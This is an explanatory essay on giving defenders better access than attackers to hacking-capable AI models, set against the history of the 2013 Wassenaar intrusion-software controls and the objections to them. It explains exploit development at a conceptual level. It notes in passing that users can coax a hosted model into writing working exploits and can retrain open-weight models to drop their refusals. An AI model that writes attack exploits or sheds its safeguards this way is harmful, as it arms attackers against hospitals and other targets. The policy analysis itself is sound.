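# Giving defenders better access to AI that can hack, and what export controls on intrusion software teach

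## What does it mean to give defenders better access than attackers?

Differential access is a policy of giving people who protect computer systems more access to AI models that can hack than attackers get. It is needed because a model that can find a flaw in a program, so that the program's maker can repair it, can usually also help someone break in through the same flaw. If a developer withholds that ability from everyone, defenders go without it, but releasing it to everyone also equips criminals and hostile states.

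In 2026, leading AI companies began giving some users more access to their cyber-capable models than others. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes two such programs. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. OpenAI, which favors wider distribution with graduated safeguards, expanded a program that gives qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

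Governments had already faced the same problem through export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among some forty states on which arms and dual-use goods to put under export control, added "intrusion software" to its list, and security researchers protested that the controls would catch their own work. In June 2026 the United States placed export controls on two AI models. Both company schemes and government controls depend on telling defenders from attackers, which is hard because much of their work is the same.

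### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A hypothetical company sells a program that hospitals use to receive scanned documents from clinics. The program sets aside memory for a file name of up to 256 characters but doesn't check the length of the names it receives. A longer name overwrites neighboring memory, including data that determines which instruction the computer runs next. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend.

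*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that helps researchers and software makers deal with one another, divides the life of such a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. In the invented case, discovery begins when a researcher feeds the program malformed documents until it crashes. Many crashes don't give an attacker a way in, so she studies the memory around the failure and builds a file name whose extra characters make the computer run a harmless instruction she chose, such as opening the calculator. She now has an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Researchers call a bare demonstration like hers a proof of concept. Because the maker has not yet issued a fix, the flaw is a zero-day.

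She has done all this on her own copy of the program. If a hospital had hired her to try the same thing on its live network, that would be penetration testing, or red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

Next she tells the company privately so that it can repair the flaw before the public hears of it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) gives companies official advice on handling such reports. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. They advise that an ideal report includes a minimized proof of concept, a written account of the problem and an assessment of its impact. The company should answer within a set time, such as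 two or three business days, rank the report by risk, write a fix and let the researcher check that it works. It should also search its code for other flaws of the same class. The exploit helps the company's engineers reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and test the fix.

The company fixes the vulnerability with a patch, a change to the software, and publishes it with an advisory. Attackers can still use the overlong file name against a hospital until the patch is installed on the hospital's own machines. In CERT/CC's table of roles, only the deployer handles the last phase, deployment, so neither the finder nor the maker can complete it. Hospital staff have to test the patch against everything else they run and find an hour when the system can go down. They have reason to be cautious. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports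 in 2024.

A criminal could feed the same program the same malformed documents, get the same crash and build the same file name as the researcher. His work would first differ when he replaced the calculator with code that gives him a lasting connection. He would also make the exploit dependable enough to work the first time on a machine he has never seen. Then he would pick a hospital, break in, take care to stay hidden and tell nobody about the flaw.

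A defender and an attacker differ in whether they have permission and in what they do after the exploit works. CISA draws a similar line. It advises companies to allow testing methods that mimic real attackers, but to limit exploitation to the minimum that confirms the flaw and to forbid such things as planting malware or copying data. Defenders and attackers may also be working on the same flaw around the same time. CISA warns that a long embargo, in which a reported flaw is kept secret until publication, does not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may discover the flaw independently. It also warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

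Security people call a tool or skill dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defense by Ee and colleagues, compares offensive and defensive abilities and finds significant overlap. Its example is automated penetration testing, which shows both defenders and attackers where a system is weak. But writing patches, keeping an inventory of the machines on a network and sorting reports by urgency mostly help defenders, and Ee and Kraprayoon want developers to favor such abilities deliberately. Covering one's tracks after a break-in mostly helps attackers, although a company that pays for a realistic test may want that too.

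Giving defenders better access is difficult because they and attackers do the same work between finding the first crash and building a working exploit. If a model refuses to write exploits for anyone, researchers can't use it to show a company that a crash matters. But the wording of a request doesn't reveal who is asking, since a researcher and a criminal could type the same sentence. Treating them differently requires information about them that isn't in the request.

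### How export control sorts recipients

Export control is an old method of sorting people by who and where they are. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it for dual-use goods, software and technology. An exporter first checks whether the Export Administration Regulations cover the item, then looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a classification number. An item that fits no entry is labeled EAR99 and often ships without a license. For a listed item, the exporter looks up the number on a chart that shows which destinations need a license.

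Whether an export needs a license also depends on the buyer and the purpose. BIS tells exporters to check the recipient against a screening list, and some end uses, such as nuclear or chemical weapons, require a license even for items that otherwise wouldn't need one. As a last step, the exporter can look for a license exception, which allows a controlled item to be exported without an individual license under stated conditions. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license and waits for a decision.

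The reach of these controls depends on what counts as an export. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", even by email. It also includes sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States, which can happen through a conversation or a look at a screen. This is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

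Suppose the regulations listed the researcher's exploit code and required a license for India, and that she worked in Boston with an Indian colleague on a temporary visa. She would need a license to show him the source code. As BIS's *Deemed exports* explains, that requirement would lapse if he became a permanent resident of the United States. It would also generally lapse if she put the code on a public website, because the regulations don't cover published information and software, with extra conditions for encryption. She could therefore need government permission to share the code privately with one colleague, but not to publish it. That rule is reasonable for scientific papers but works poorly for coordinated disclosure, which aims to keep the details private until the patch is ready.

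### Programs that travel and models that stay put

Export controls first applied to physical goods and later to files. Once a copied program or a physical shipment reaches the recipient, the sender cannot see how the recipient uses it or get it back, so most of the control has to come before the transfer.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Every use therefore passes through the provider, which gives the provider a kind of control that exporters who hand over copies of their software have never had. The provider can record each use, block it, limit how much a customer does in a day, or close the account. It can also run the same model under different rules for different people, so that a verified researcher gets help with a proof of concept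 and an anonymous user is refused.

Export law has been slow to adapt to this. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with foreign customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS ruled that such use is not an export of software, because the customer only sends data and receives processed data back, but said it might involve an export of technology. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), says the opinion helped online software services grow because providers didn't have to treat each customer interaction as a possible export.

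Congress has considered closing the gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, and as of March, according to Latham & Watkins, the bill was in a Senate committee. BIS has since acted on one part of the problem. The law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a November 16 rule adds controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data-center activities involving remote access to computing power. A rule written for renting chips to train or run one's own model does not necessarily cover sending questions to a model that someone else runs.

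The provider can control access to a hosted model, but not what users do with its output. If a user persuades the model to write a working exploit and saves it, they can still copy and share the file after the provider closes their account. The provider also can't be sure of a user's intent from a record of their requests, though a long record may give a fair idea of it.

Open-weight models are outside this arrangement because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The developer can't see how the model is used or close a user's account. Safeguards, meaning trained refusals and separate filters, are weak protection because the user can retrain the model to stop refusing and leave out the filters. Export control also offers little help if published parameters count as published software. How long restrictions on a hosted model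 help defenders therefore depends mainly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate the lag at about eight months, based on past trends. If that holds, restricting a hosted model gives defenders some months before attackers can run a comparable model on their own hardware.

### From structured access to differential access

The idea of using a provider's control over a model for safety is older than the present schemes. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) appeared when researchers were still arguing mainly over whether to publish potentially dangerous models. The paper proposed that the developer instead keep the model and offer controlled, arm's-length use of it. The developer would restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Hosting the model serves the second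 purpose, because users cannot alter a model they do not have.

Structured access separates safe uses from dangerous ones. That line is hard to draw for exploit writing, as the invented case shows, so the natural next step is to separate users, as Ee and colleagues did in 2025. They define differential access as deciding who may use AI systems with strong hacking abilities, and on what terms, so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They offer developers a range of approaches, from open promotion to near-total denial of access. In one of their examples, a developer has a new model that can identify complex vulnerabilities and decides to use it to clean up widely used open-source code. Before any broader release, the developer gives vetted researchers and the code's maintainers an AI agent built for that purpose.

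They criticized developers for deciding access based on how a capability might do harm, without asking whether important defenders could safely use it. A year later, Ee and Kraprayoon stressed that "differential" refers to the gap between attackers and defenders, and that the aim is to widen it as much as possible.

The definition is useful if read roughly as what defenders can do minus what attackers can do. Releasing a model to everyone helps both sides, but attackers may gain faster because criminals, unlike hospitals, can try a new tool without anyone's approval. Withholding the model from everyone leaves the difference unchanged only while attackers have no other source. Ee and colleagues doubt that this lasts, because attackers can use open models just behind the frontier or steal an advanced one, and states can build their own. They call the resulting danger an "offensive overhang",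 in which attackers use capabilities that careful developers have kept from defenders.

The same subtraction shows how a scheme can fail even if no criminal ever gets an account. Giving a large software company access to a model doesn't help a water utility until someone turns the model's findings into patches and someone else installs them, and many utilities are short of people to do either. Giving the utility direct access might help, but it would also put a powerful tool in an organization with weak security. Ee and colleagues expect the chosen defenders to become valuable targets because they hold such tools. A short list of members is easier to guard, but it leaves out many of the places where a break-in would do the most harm.

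## What did the 2013 controls on intrusion software cover?

The 2013 controls grew out of a scandal over companies that sold hacking tools to governments. According to the American digital-rights group EFF, Egyptian protesters in 2011, during the Arab Spring, found records from the maker of FinFisher, a commercial spying kit, in an abandoned state security building. *From Bahrain With Love* (2012), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, analyzed malware aimed at Bahraini dissidents. The malware appeared to be FinSpy, the part of FinFisher that takes over a victim's device. A British company, Gamma International, distributed the kit.

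The Intercept's *Leaked Files German Spy Company Helped Bahrain Track Arab Spring Protesters* (2014) later quoted support messages between the company and a customer in Bahrain. In November 2011 the customer wrote that it was using all 30 of its "target licenses". In December it asked for urgent help because it was losing data.

Britain had little legal power to restrict such sales. According to Export Law Blog, the government could require a license for FinSpy only because the program used encryption, which was already on the control list. On that reasoning, a similar product without encryption would not have needed a license.

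Britain and France each proposed more direct controls. Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls, reports in *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* that the British proposal covered "offensive cyber tools" and the French one covered systems that monitor internet traffic in bulk. The Wassenaar members adopted both in December 2013. Bromley (2017), in *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology*, traces the decision partly to reports by the press and campaigners about Western suppliers to Middle Eastern governments.

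Concern about cyber attacks, as well as human rights, motivated the controls. A British export-control official, whose slides appear in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), began his account of the problem with cyber attacks by criminals and states. To prevent repression, a licensing officer has to ask who is buying a tool and whom they will spy on, whereas to stop dangerous tools from spreading, the officer can look at what the tool does. The negotiators defined intrusion software only by what it does.

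### The definition, clause by clause

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015), which contains the 2013 wording, classifies a program as intrusion software only if it both gets past a device's defenses and does one of several things to the device.

The program must be "specially designed or modified" either to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, and the list gives three examples. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running instructions stored in memory meant for data. Address space layout randomization puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory so an attacker can't easily find them. Sandboxing confines a program so it can't reach the rest of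 the machine.

The program must also do at least one of two things. It may extract data from the device or modify data on it. Or it may change the normal course of another program "in order to allow the execution of externally provided instructions". In short:

(avoids monitoring OR defeats protections) AND (takes or changes data OR runs outside instructions)

If the hospital program with the overlong file name runs on a computer with data execution prevention, the researcher's exploit has to defeat that protection to open the calculator. It then makes the program run instructions she supplied. Her harmless demonstration is therefore intrusion software, just like the criminal's version. The definition does not depend on malice, permission or who owns the computer.

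The scope of the controls depends heavily on the phrase "specially designed". The list doesn't define the phrase, which appears without the quotation marks used for defined terms. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* warned that most countries had no definition either, which had long confused exporters. The phrase does at least exclude programs that are only incidentally useful for a break-in.

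Notes to the definition exclude debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program and inspect its memory, and reverse-engineering tools, which help someone work out how a program functions without its source code. The notes also exclude copy-protection software, programs for tracking or recovering devices, and hypervisors, which run virtual computers on a real one.

### Controlling the tools around the spyware

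Intrusion software itself never went on the control list. The definition supplies a term that three new entries use:

- **4.A.5** covers systems, equipment and components made to generate, run, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- **4.D.4** covers software made for the same purposes.
- **4.E.1.c** covers technology, which here means technical information and assistance, for the development of intrusion software.

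The British official's slides give two reasons for leaving out the intrusion software itself. Each instance of it is different, and taking any infected device abroad, such as a phone with spyware on it, could have been an export violation. Officials who worked on the text told Privacy International that it was also left out because a control on malware would have hampered antivirus companies and researchers, who send each other samples.

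The controls covered some of a spyware company's products but not others. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson examined the manuals and brochures of FinFisher and an Italian competitor, Hacking Team. FinSpy, which sits on the victim's device, is intrusion software and so falls under none of the three entries. The console operators use to manage infected devices and read the stolen data falls under 4.D.4, as does FinFly Web, which builds fake websites that trick people into installing the spyware. FinFly ISP, a device installed at an internet provider to insert spyware into customers' downloads, falls under 4.A.5.

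This was a sensible way to reach the companies behind the scandal. A government customer can do little with FinSpy without a console, and it needs the seller's help to keep the whole system running. Anderson argues that this dependence makes such products easier to control than most goods, because the seller can notice when a customer's needs or network change.

Entry 4.E.1.c, by contrast, applies to knowledge for developing the intrusion software itself, not just the console. The list defines "development" as everything before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. An exporter could therefore need a license to send an explanation of how to write an exploit abroad, but not to send the exploit itself.

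General notes at the front of the list narrow the software and technology entries. Software is exempt if it is in the public domain, meaning its makers have put no limits on passing it on. It is also exempt if sellers offer it at retail without restriction and users can install it without substantial help. Technology is exempt if it is in the public domain or counts as basic scientific research. As a result, the controls don't cover crude spyware. Anderson contrasts BlackShades, which anyone could buy for $40, with FinFisher, which cost at least €1,170 per device and whose maker said it sold only to government agencies.

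The French entry, 5.A.1.j, was much narrower. It covers surveillance systems for the network of a large internet provider, but only if they extract and index the content of messages, search it by details such as a name or email address, and also map people's relationships. Privacy International thought the French entry too narrow and the intrusion software definition too broad.

### The American proposal of May 2015

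Wassenaar members have to put changes to the list into their own law. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that this happens automatically in Israel, because the country's export law refers to the current list. The European Union added the new entries in 2014. In the United States, BIS published a draft on May 20, 2015, and gave the public two months to comment.

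The draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a license for every destination except Canada and removed most exceptions to that requirement. Many security products contain encryption, and their makers could often export them under License Exception ENC, which exempts most encryption products from individual licensing. Products under the new entries would have lost that exception but still had to meet the registration and review rules for encryption. The bureau expected to make up for this by issuing broad licenses for certain users and destinations.

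BIS also withdrew the exception for mass-market software. A security tool sold to the general public could then need a license, although the Wassenaar list exempts such software. The only remaining exception was for certain exports to the US government or on its behalf.

BIS proposed to favor license applications for three groups of recipients: American companies and their subsidiaries outside countries of concern, established commercial partners in allied countries, and government users in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It would judge other applications case by case, with human rights among the considerations. But it would presumptively deny applications for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine. The presumption appears to apply even to the favored recipients. It could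 also cover much more than spyware, since a penetration-testing product that lets customers load their own exploits arguably supports zero-days.

Applicants would have to describe what the product does and, if BIS asked, supply the relevant parts of its source code. BIS read 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 to cover penetration-testing products that use intrusion software. It read 4.E.1.c to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which describes much of what security companies do. BIS admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have and asked companies whether the rule would harm their legitimate research.

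Researchers objected at once, and BIS responded with a list of frequently asked questions. In the answers that EFF quoted, BIS said that published information would stay outside the rules, and that speakers could send material to conference organizers in advance if they intended to publish it there. The exemptions for public-domain technology and basic research would apply, even though the draft had not repeated them. A researcher would not need a license to send a software maker a proof of concept.

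Another answer, however, treated "information on how to prepare the exploit for delivery" as controlled. EFF could not see how a researcher could submit a working proof of concept without sharing that information. It also pointed out that many reports to software makers are never made public, or only in part, and the assurance about publication did not help with those. EFF asked BIS whether a report would need a license if the maker planned to fix the flaw without disclosing it.

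### The British reading

British officials published their own guidance in 2015, and the University of Cambridge (2015) passed it on to its researchers that September. According to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, the guidance kept the exemption for mass-market software and said that the government did not want to inhibit security research. It was not legally binding. The government aimed to decide most license applications within 20 days and 99 percent within 60.

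Britain still required licenses for penetration-testing tools that did not qualify as mass-market, even when a company sent one to its own office abroad. The guidance also tried to separate harmless research from dangerous research. Tom Cross, the chief technology officer of a security startup, read it as controlling research that explained how to defeat protections and run instructions supplied from outside. Such research would probably not be controlled if it only described making a calculator open. Cross objected that opening the calculator also involves running outside instructions. He was right about the technology, since someone who can make a machine open the calculator can usually make it run more harmful programs.

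By 2017 the British official's slides gave a simpler list. He counted penetration-testing software and a malware toolkit for law enforcement as controlled, but not malware samples, open-source testing tools or bug bounty reports, which researchers send to companies for a reward. This was narrower than the American draft, mainly because it excluded bug reports and mass-market tools. It still covered testing tools that a company sold only to selected customers.

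### Five items against the text

The table applies the three sets of rules to five things that might cross a border. The reasoning below it follows the Wassenaar text.

| Item | Wassenaar text | American draft | British reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware console | Controlled | Controlled, denial likely | Controlled |
| Penetration-testing framework | Controlled unless public or on open retail sale | Controlled unless public | Controlled unless public or mass-market |
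| Debugger | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Proof-of-concept exploit | Not controlled | No license needed to send it to the software maker | Not controlled |
| Private bug report sent abroad | Controlled if it explains how to build the exploit | Unclear | Bug bounty reports not controlled |

The console clearly falls under 4.D.4. It exists to operate spyware, and that spyware is intrusion software because it hides from antivirus products and extracts data. The exemptions don't apply, because the company sells the console only to governments and helps them install it.

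A penetration-testing framework is a toolkit that stores exploits, attaches code for them to run and sends them to a target. It generates and delivers intrusion software, so 4.D.4 covers it unless an exemption applies. Anderson places Metasploit, a widely used framework, outside the controls because it is open source and available to the public. But some sellers supply such tools only to security professionals, to keep them away from criminals. These sellers are no longer selling "without restriction" and can lose the retail exemption, so the controls put a heavier burden on them than on less careful sellers.

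Debuggers are not controlled because the definition of intrusion software excludes them by name. They would probably fall outside the controls anyway, since programmers use them mostly to find ordinary mistakes and none are specially designed for break-ins. The exclusion covers only the tool. A researcher's notes on how to turn a crash into an exploit are a separate item.

The researcher can send her proof-of-concept exploit abroad unless some other entry applies. If the exploit defeats a protection and runs instructions from outside, it is intrusion software, but intrusion software itself is not on the list. An exploit that defeats no protection isn't intrusion software. She could not send a program that builds new exploits for different versions of the hospital software as freely, because 4.D.4 covers programs designed to generate intrusion software.

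The private bug report is the hardest of the five to classify. A short report that the program crashes when a file name exceeds 256 characters describes a flaw but not how to defeat a protection. A fuller report explains how the researcher got past data execution prevention and made her own instructions run. That is technical information for developing intrusion software, so on a plain reading it falls under 4.E.1.c. The report is not in the public domain, because she is keeping it private until the company has a patch. It is also hard to call the report basic research, since the list limits that term to work without a specific practical aim.

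The people who wrote the controls did not want this result. Officials told Privacy International that the controls would not affect vulnerability reporting, and Anderson thought they did not cover private research on exploits either. Their view fits the purpose of the controls better than the wording of 4.E.1.c. A researcher in Boston who emailed a full report to a software maker in Germany would have had to rely on such assurances, because the entry had no exemption for telling a company how to fix its product.

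## Why did security researchers object to the controls?

BIS had asked the public whether its draft would harm legitimate research, and it received more than 260 comments by the July 2015 deadline. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official responsible for export rules, described them as generally all negative at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees on January 12, 2016 (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Wassenaar*, 2016).

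A better American rule could have resolved the objections to BIS's own choices, such as dropping the exemption for mass-market software. Other objections were to the Wassenaar text itself, which 31 countries had put into effect by the time of the hearing.

### Ordinary programming that fits the definition

Seven months before the American draft, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argued that the definition of intrusion software describes methods programmers use every day. Its main example is Detours, a Microsoft code library that rewrites part of another program in memory so that the program runs extra instructions at a chosen point. Companies use Detours to repair, monitor and debug software, and malware authors like it because it makes such changes easy. BlackIce, the first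 personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system in a similar way.

Hot-patching, which means repairing a program while it runs, fits the definition more closely. Operators use it for servers that they need to keep running. The patching tool first has to find the pieces of the program that address space layout randomization has scattered around memory. Finding them defeats a protective countermeasure, and the tool then makes the program run instructions from outside.

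In his comment to BIS, Bratus (2015) also pointed to tools that defenders build to deal with malware. Antivirus companies run captured malware in a sealed environment to see what it does, and the software that creates this environment is designed to communicate with intrusion software. Cisco had recently released a tool that attacked the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover the victim's decryption key. Bratus considered Cisco's tool an exploit by every test in the definition.

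BIS partly answered this objection. It said that antivirus programs and automatic updaters fell outside the controls, since an updater may have to interact with a computer's protections but does not defeat them. The definition also covers only programs specially designed to hide themselves or defeat protections, which excludes some of the examples. Detours redirects other programs, but its purpose is not to hide. The Firefox add-ons that Bratus and colleagues also cite neither hide themselves nor defeat protections. The objection is much harder to answer for hot-patching, malware analysis and ransomware recovery, because tools for these tasks are meant to get past protections or handle live malware.

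Ann Ganzer, who headed the American delegation at Wassenaar, told the hearing that the negotiators had meant to control software suites that let an operator take data from a system, or change it, without the owner's knowledge. The definition has no condition about the owner's knowledge, which would have excluded most of these defensive tools.

Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning roughly software that sends out data it did not create, without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. They reasoned that surveillance can't happen unless the data reaches whoever is watching. Their definition describes spyware better than the Wassenaar wording does, but it would miss a company that sold only the means of breaking in and left its customer to add the part that copies the data.

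### Explaining how an exploit works

The most serious objection was to the control on technology for developing intrusion software. BIS tried to separate knowing about a vulnerability from knowing how to exploit it. In answers that Bratus reproduces, BIS said nobody would need a license to share information on how to find a vulnerability, what causes it or how to test it. The control would apply to technical data for making an exploit that reliably defeats protections and extracts information.

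Bratus replied that this would restrict the research that software makers need most. Makers have more bugs than they can fix, so they give low priority to those that existing protections already block. They urgently need to hear about the ones an attacker can exploit with the protections switched on, and the draft controlled explanations of how to do that. A researcher could still send the exploit by itself, but the maker's engineers would have to work out again what she already knew. They might also fix too little. In the hospital example, they could block her particular file name without adding the missing length check. Bratus points to flaws in the public CVE catalog that makers first rated as minor and had to upgrade to critical after several rounds with the researcher.

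The same problem affected tools that build exploits automatically. Such a tool searches a program for flaws and produces a working exploit, which proves that a flaw is dangerous, so the program's developers know to fix it first. The draft controlled these tools unless their makers published them, but Bratus notes that the startups developing them keep them confidential to protect their investment.

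EFF (2015) reported that Randy Wheeler, a BIS official, tried to reassure callers on a public conference call that vulnerability research was not controlled, but said that software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale would be. EFF answered that researchers use the same tools for both purposes, and that an academic proof of concept differs from an exploit for sale only in having no price. That slightly overstates the similarity, because buyers usually want more reliability than a demonstration needs. But EFF was right that the tools are the same, which is a problem for a rule that controls software.

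Privacy International, which had campaigned for the control, gave the best defense of it. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that the rules placed no restrictions on researching, developing or selling exploits. Its formal comment to BIS explained that technology falls under the entry only if it is "required" for developing intrusion software. In export law, this means the technology is peculiarly responsible for the features that put the software within the definition. General knowledge about computers or bugs would not qualify.

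But the same comment conceded that a researcher who drew up a plan for such an exploit and sent it to a foreign company would need a license. It also accepted that the exemption for public information was inadequate, because much security research never becomes public and some of it shouldn't. Wolf told the hearing that BIS had become worried about this entry while writing the rule, so it took the unprecedented step of publishing a draft for comment instead of a final rule. This objection is almost entirely valid, because both supporters and regulators conceded the point.

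Industry witnesses sometimes overstated the licensing burden. Iain Mulholland, who ran product security at the software company VMware, described a report from a researcher in Poland whose parent company was in the Netherlands. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the patch were in India. He said that sharing the exploit code among them would have required a license at nearly every step. Fewer steps would have needed one, because the American draft required no license for Canada, the European Union generally lets dual-use items move freely between its members, and BIS did not propose to control the exploit code itself. But a written explanation of the exploit, sent from California to India, would still have required a license.

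### Waiting for a license during an attack

Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec told the hearing that her company held fewer than a dozen export licenses and would need at least 1,000 more. Symantec took six months on average to prepare an application. Cristin Goodwin, a Microsoft lawyer, said that her company received over 1,000 vulnerability reports a year and might need three to five licenses for each. She understood that this would be more licenses than the Commerce Department granted in total.

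Goodwin also described a German infrastructure company that suspects an intruder on its network and calls in an American security firm. The firm would have to wait weeks or months for permission to bring its tools, while the intruder stayed on the network. Bratus quotes another case from Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies. An American company owns a penetration-testing product with an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw, and the administrator at a foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for that flaw. Headquarters could apply for a license to send her the product, or it could run the test from the United States, which would probably mean relaxing some of the subsidiary's defenses to let the traffic in.

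According to Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers*, the Commerce Department said that exporters would not need a separate license for each shipment. An exporter who specified the countries, technologies and intended uses could get a license valid for four years. One such license might have covered Arce's subsidiary for every test in that period. Microsoft's estimate would also be much lower if one license could cover many reports. Symantec's six months was the time it took to develop an application, not the time the government took to decide.

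Broad licenses work less well when the exporter can't name the other party in advance. VMware takes vulnerability reports through a single email address. Its staff answer in rotation from several countries, and half of them are outside the United States or are foreign nationals, so someone who writes to that address doesn't know where the message is going. A security firm also can't list in a license application who will be attacked next year. The objection about delay is therefore strong for emergencies and first reports from strangers, but weaker for routine work inside one company.

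### Research teams with foreign members

Bratus leads graduate students, many of them foreign nationals, so he would have faced the rule on deemed exports in his laboratory. Universities can usually rely on the exemption for research they intend to publish. But his group had studied the security of "smart grid" devices, the networked equipment that electricity companies use, and got access to them only by signing confidentiality agreements. Research under such an agreement may not qualify for the exemption, and he would have needed a license to discuss some of it with his students.

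Companies had the same difficulty on a larger scale. BIS confirmed that the draft contained no exception for deemed exports or for transfers within a company. Synack, which tests its customers' security, worked with researchers in 35 countries. According to Lemos (2015), in *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, its chief technology officer said that such a rule would make the business untenable. Representative Jim Langevin of Rhode Island warned in his comment to BIS that a company would need a license to share a vulnerability internally if a foreign national would receive the exploit, according to Defense Daily's *Congressman, Industry and NGOs Warn U.S. Cyber Proposals on Wassenaar Too Broad*.

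These critics read the draft correctly, but the problem was among the draft's easiest to fix, because BIS could have written an exception for employees and subsidiaries. At the hearing, Representative Robin Kelly asked Mulholland whether an exemption within companies would be enough, and he said no, because VMware needs information about threats from anyone, anywhere. That is a good reason to want more than this exemption, but it doesn't show that the exemption would have failed to keep teams together.

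### The cost for small firms and lone researchers

A complicated law can discourage people from doing things it allows, because they can't afford to find out whether it applies to them or can't risk being wrong. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Privacy International expected this effect among individuals and small companies unfamiliar with export law, even where their work was exempt. It asked BIS to put the exemptions into the rule itself, because it did not consider published answers or telephone advice authoritative enough to rely on.

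Mulholland told Roll Call that many security researchers work in one- or two-person shops that would stop sharing information rather than apply for a license. At the hearing, he said some researchers might give up, others might publish their findings openly, and the rest might sell to the highest bidder on the black market. Publishing openly needs no license, but it tells attackers about the flaw at the same time as the software maker.

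Mulholland's own evidence suggests that this had not happened in Europe. The new controls took effect in the European Union at the start of 2015, and VMware worked with several small European research organizations during the year before the hearing. Those researchers may have thought they were exempt or never heard of the rules. The controls may also have deterred other researchers from sending reports, which nobody could count, but reports kept arriving during the first year.

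American enforcement might have frightened people more. Bratus and colleagues had predicted a widening gap between those who could withstand the controls' chilling effect and those who couldn't. A company with an export lawyer would probably cope better than a student, but the comments don't show how large the gap would have been.

### Attackers who never apply

Dragos Ruiu, who organizes security conferences and hacking contests, told Threatpost that the agreement "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys." Mulholland made the same argument to the subcommittees. He showed them an enlarged printout of 40 lines of code for Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and pointed out that he could spread the code with a photocopier or an email. He also said that 165 countries were outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

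Vann Van Diepen of the State Department replied that governments also control exports of dangerous pathogens, even though people can dig many of them out of their own backyards and the organisms copy themselves. He thought those controls had still served American security well. Langevin told Van Diepen that he disagreed.

Van Diepen was right that an export control can be worth having even if some people evade it, but its value depends on what the buyer loses when an export is refused. A criminal who can copy 40 lines of code loses nothing, while a government that buys spyware loses more because it depends on continuing help from the seller, a company that regulators can locate. Ruiu's complaint is therefore a good argument against using export controls to stop crime, but a weaker one against using them on spyware companies.

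Some defenders of the controls agreed. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (Anderson, 2015), a joint submission with EFF, Human Rights Watch and three other organizations, urged BIS not to use export controls against every digital threat from international criminals. It called that approach inefficient and ineffective and noted that other laws already deal with criminals.

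However, even a company with an address can get a license, and a licensing rule blocks only the sales that a government is willing to refuse. Goodwin told the hearing that Italy had licensed Hacking Team to continue selling its spyware, and that leaked emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan. The emails are poor evidence that licensing had failed. According to Privacy International, the company was under no export restrictions before the new controls, and some of its sales may date from that time.

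### Harm that had happened and harm that people expected

BIS withdrew its draft in late July 2015, so it never applied to anyone. Every estimate of its effects is a prediction, including the 1,000 licenses at Symantec and the months of waiting in Germany. Evidence of actual harm had to come from countries that had already adopted the Wassenaar text.

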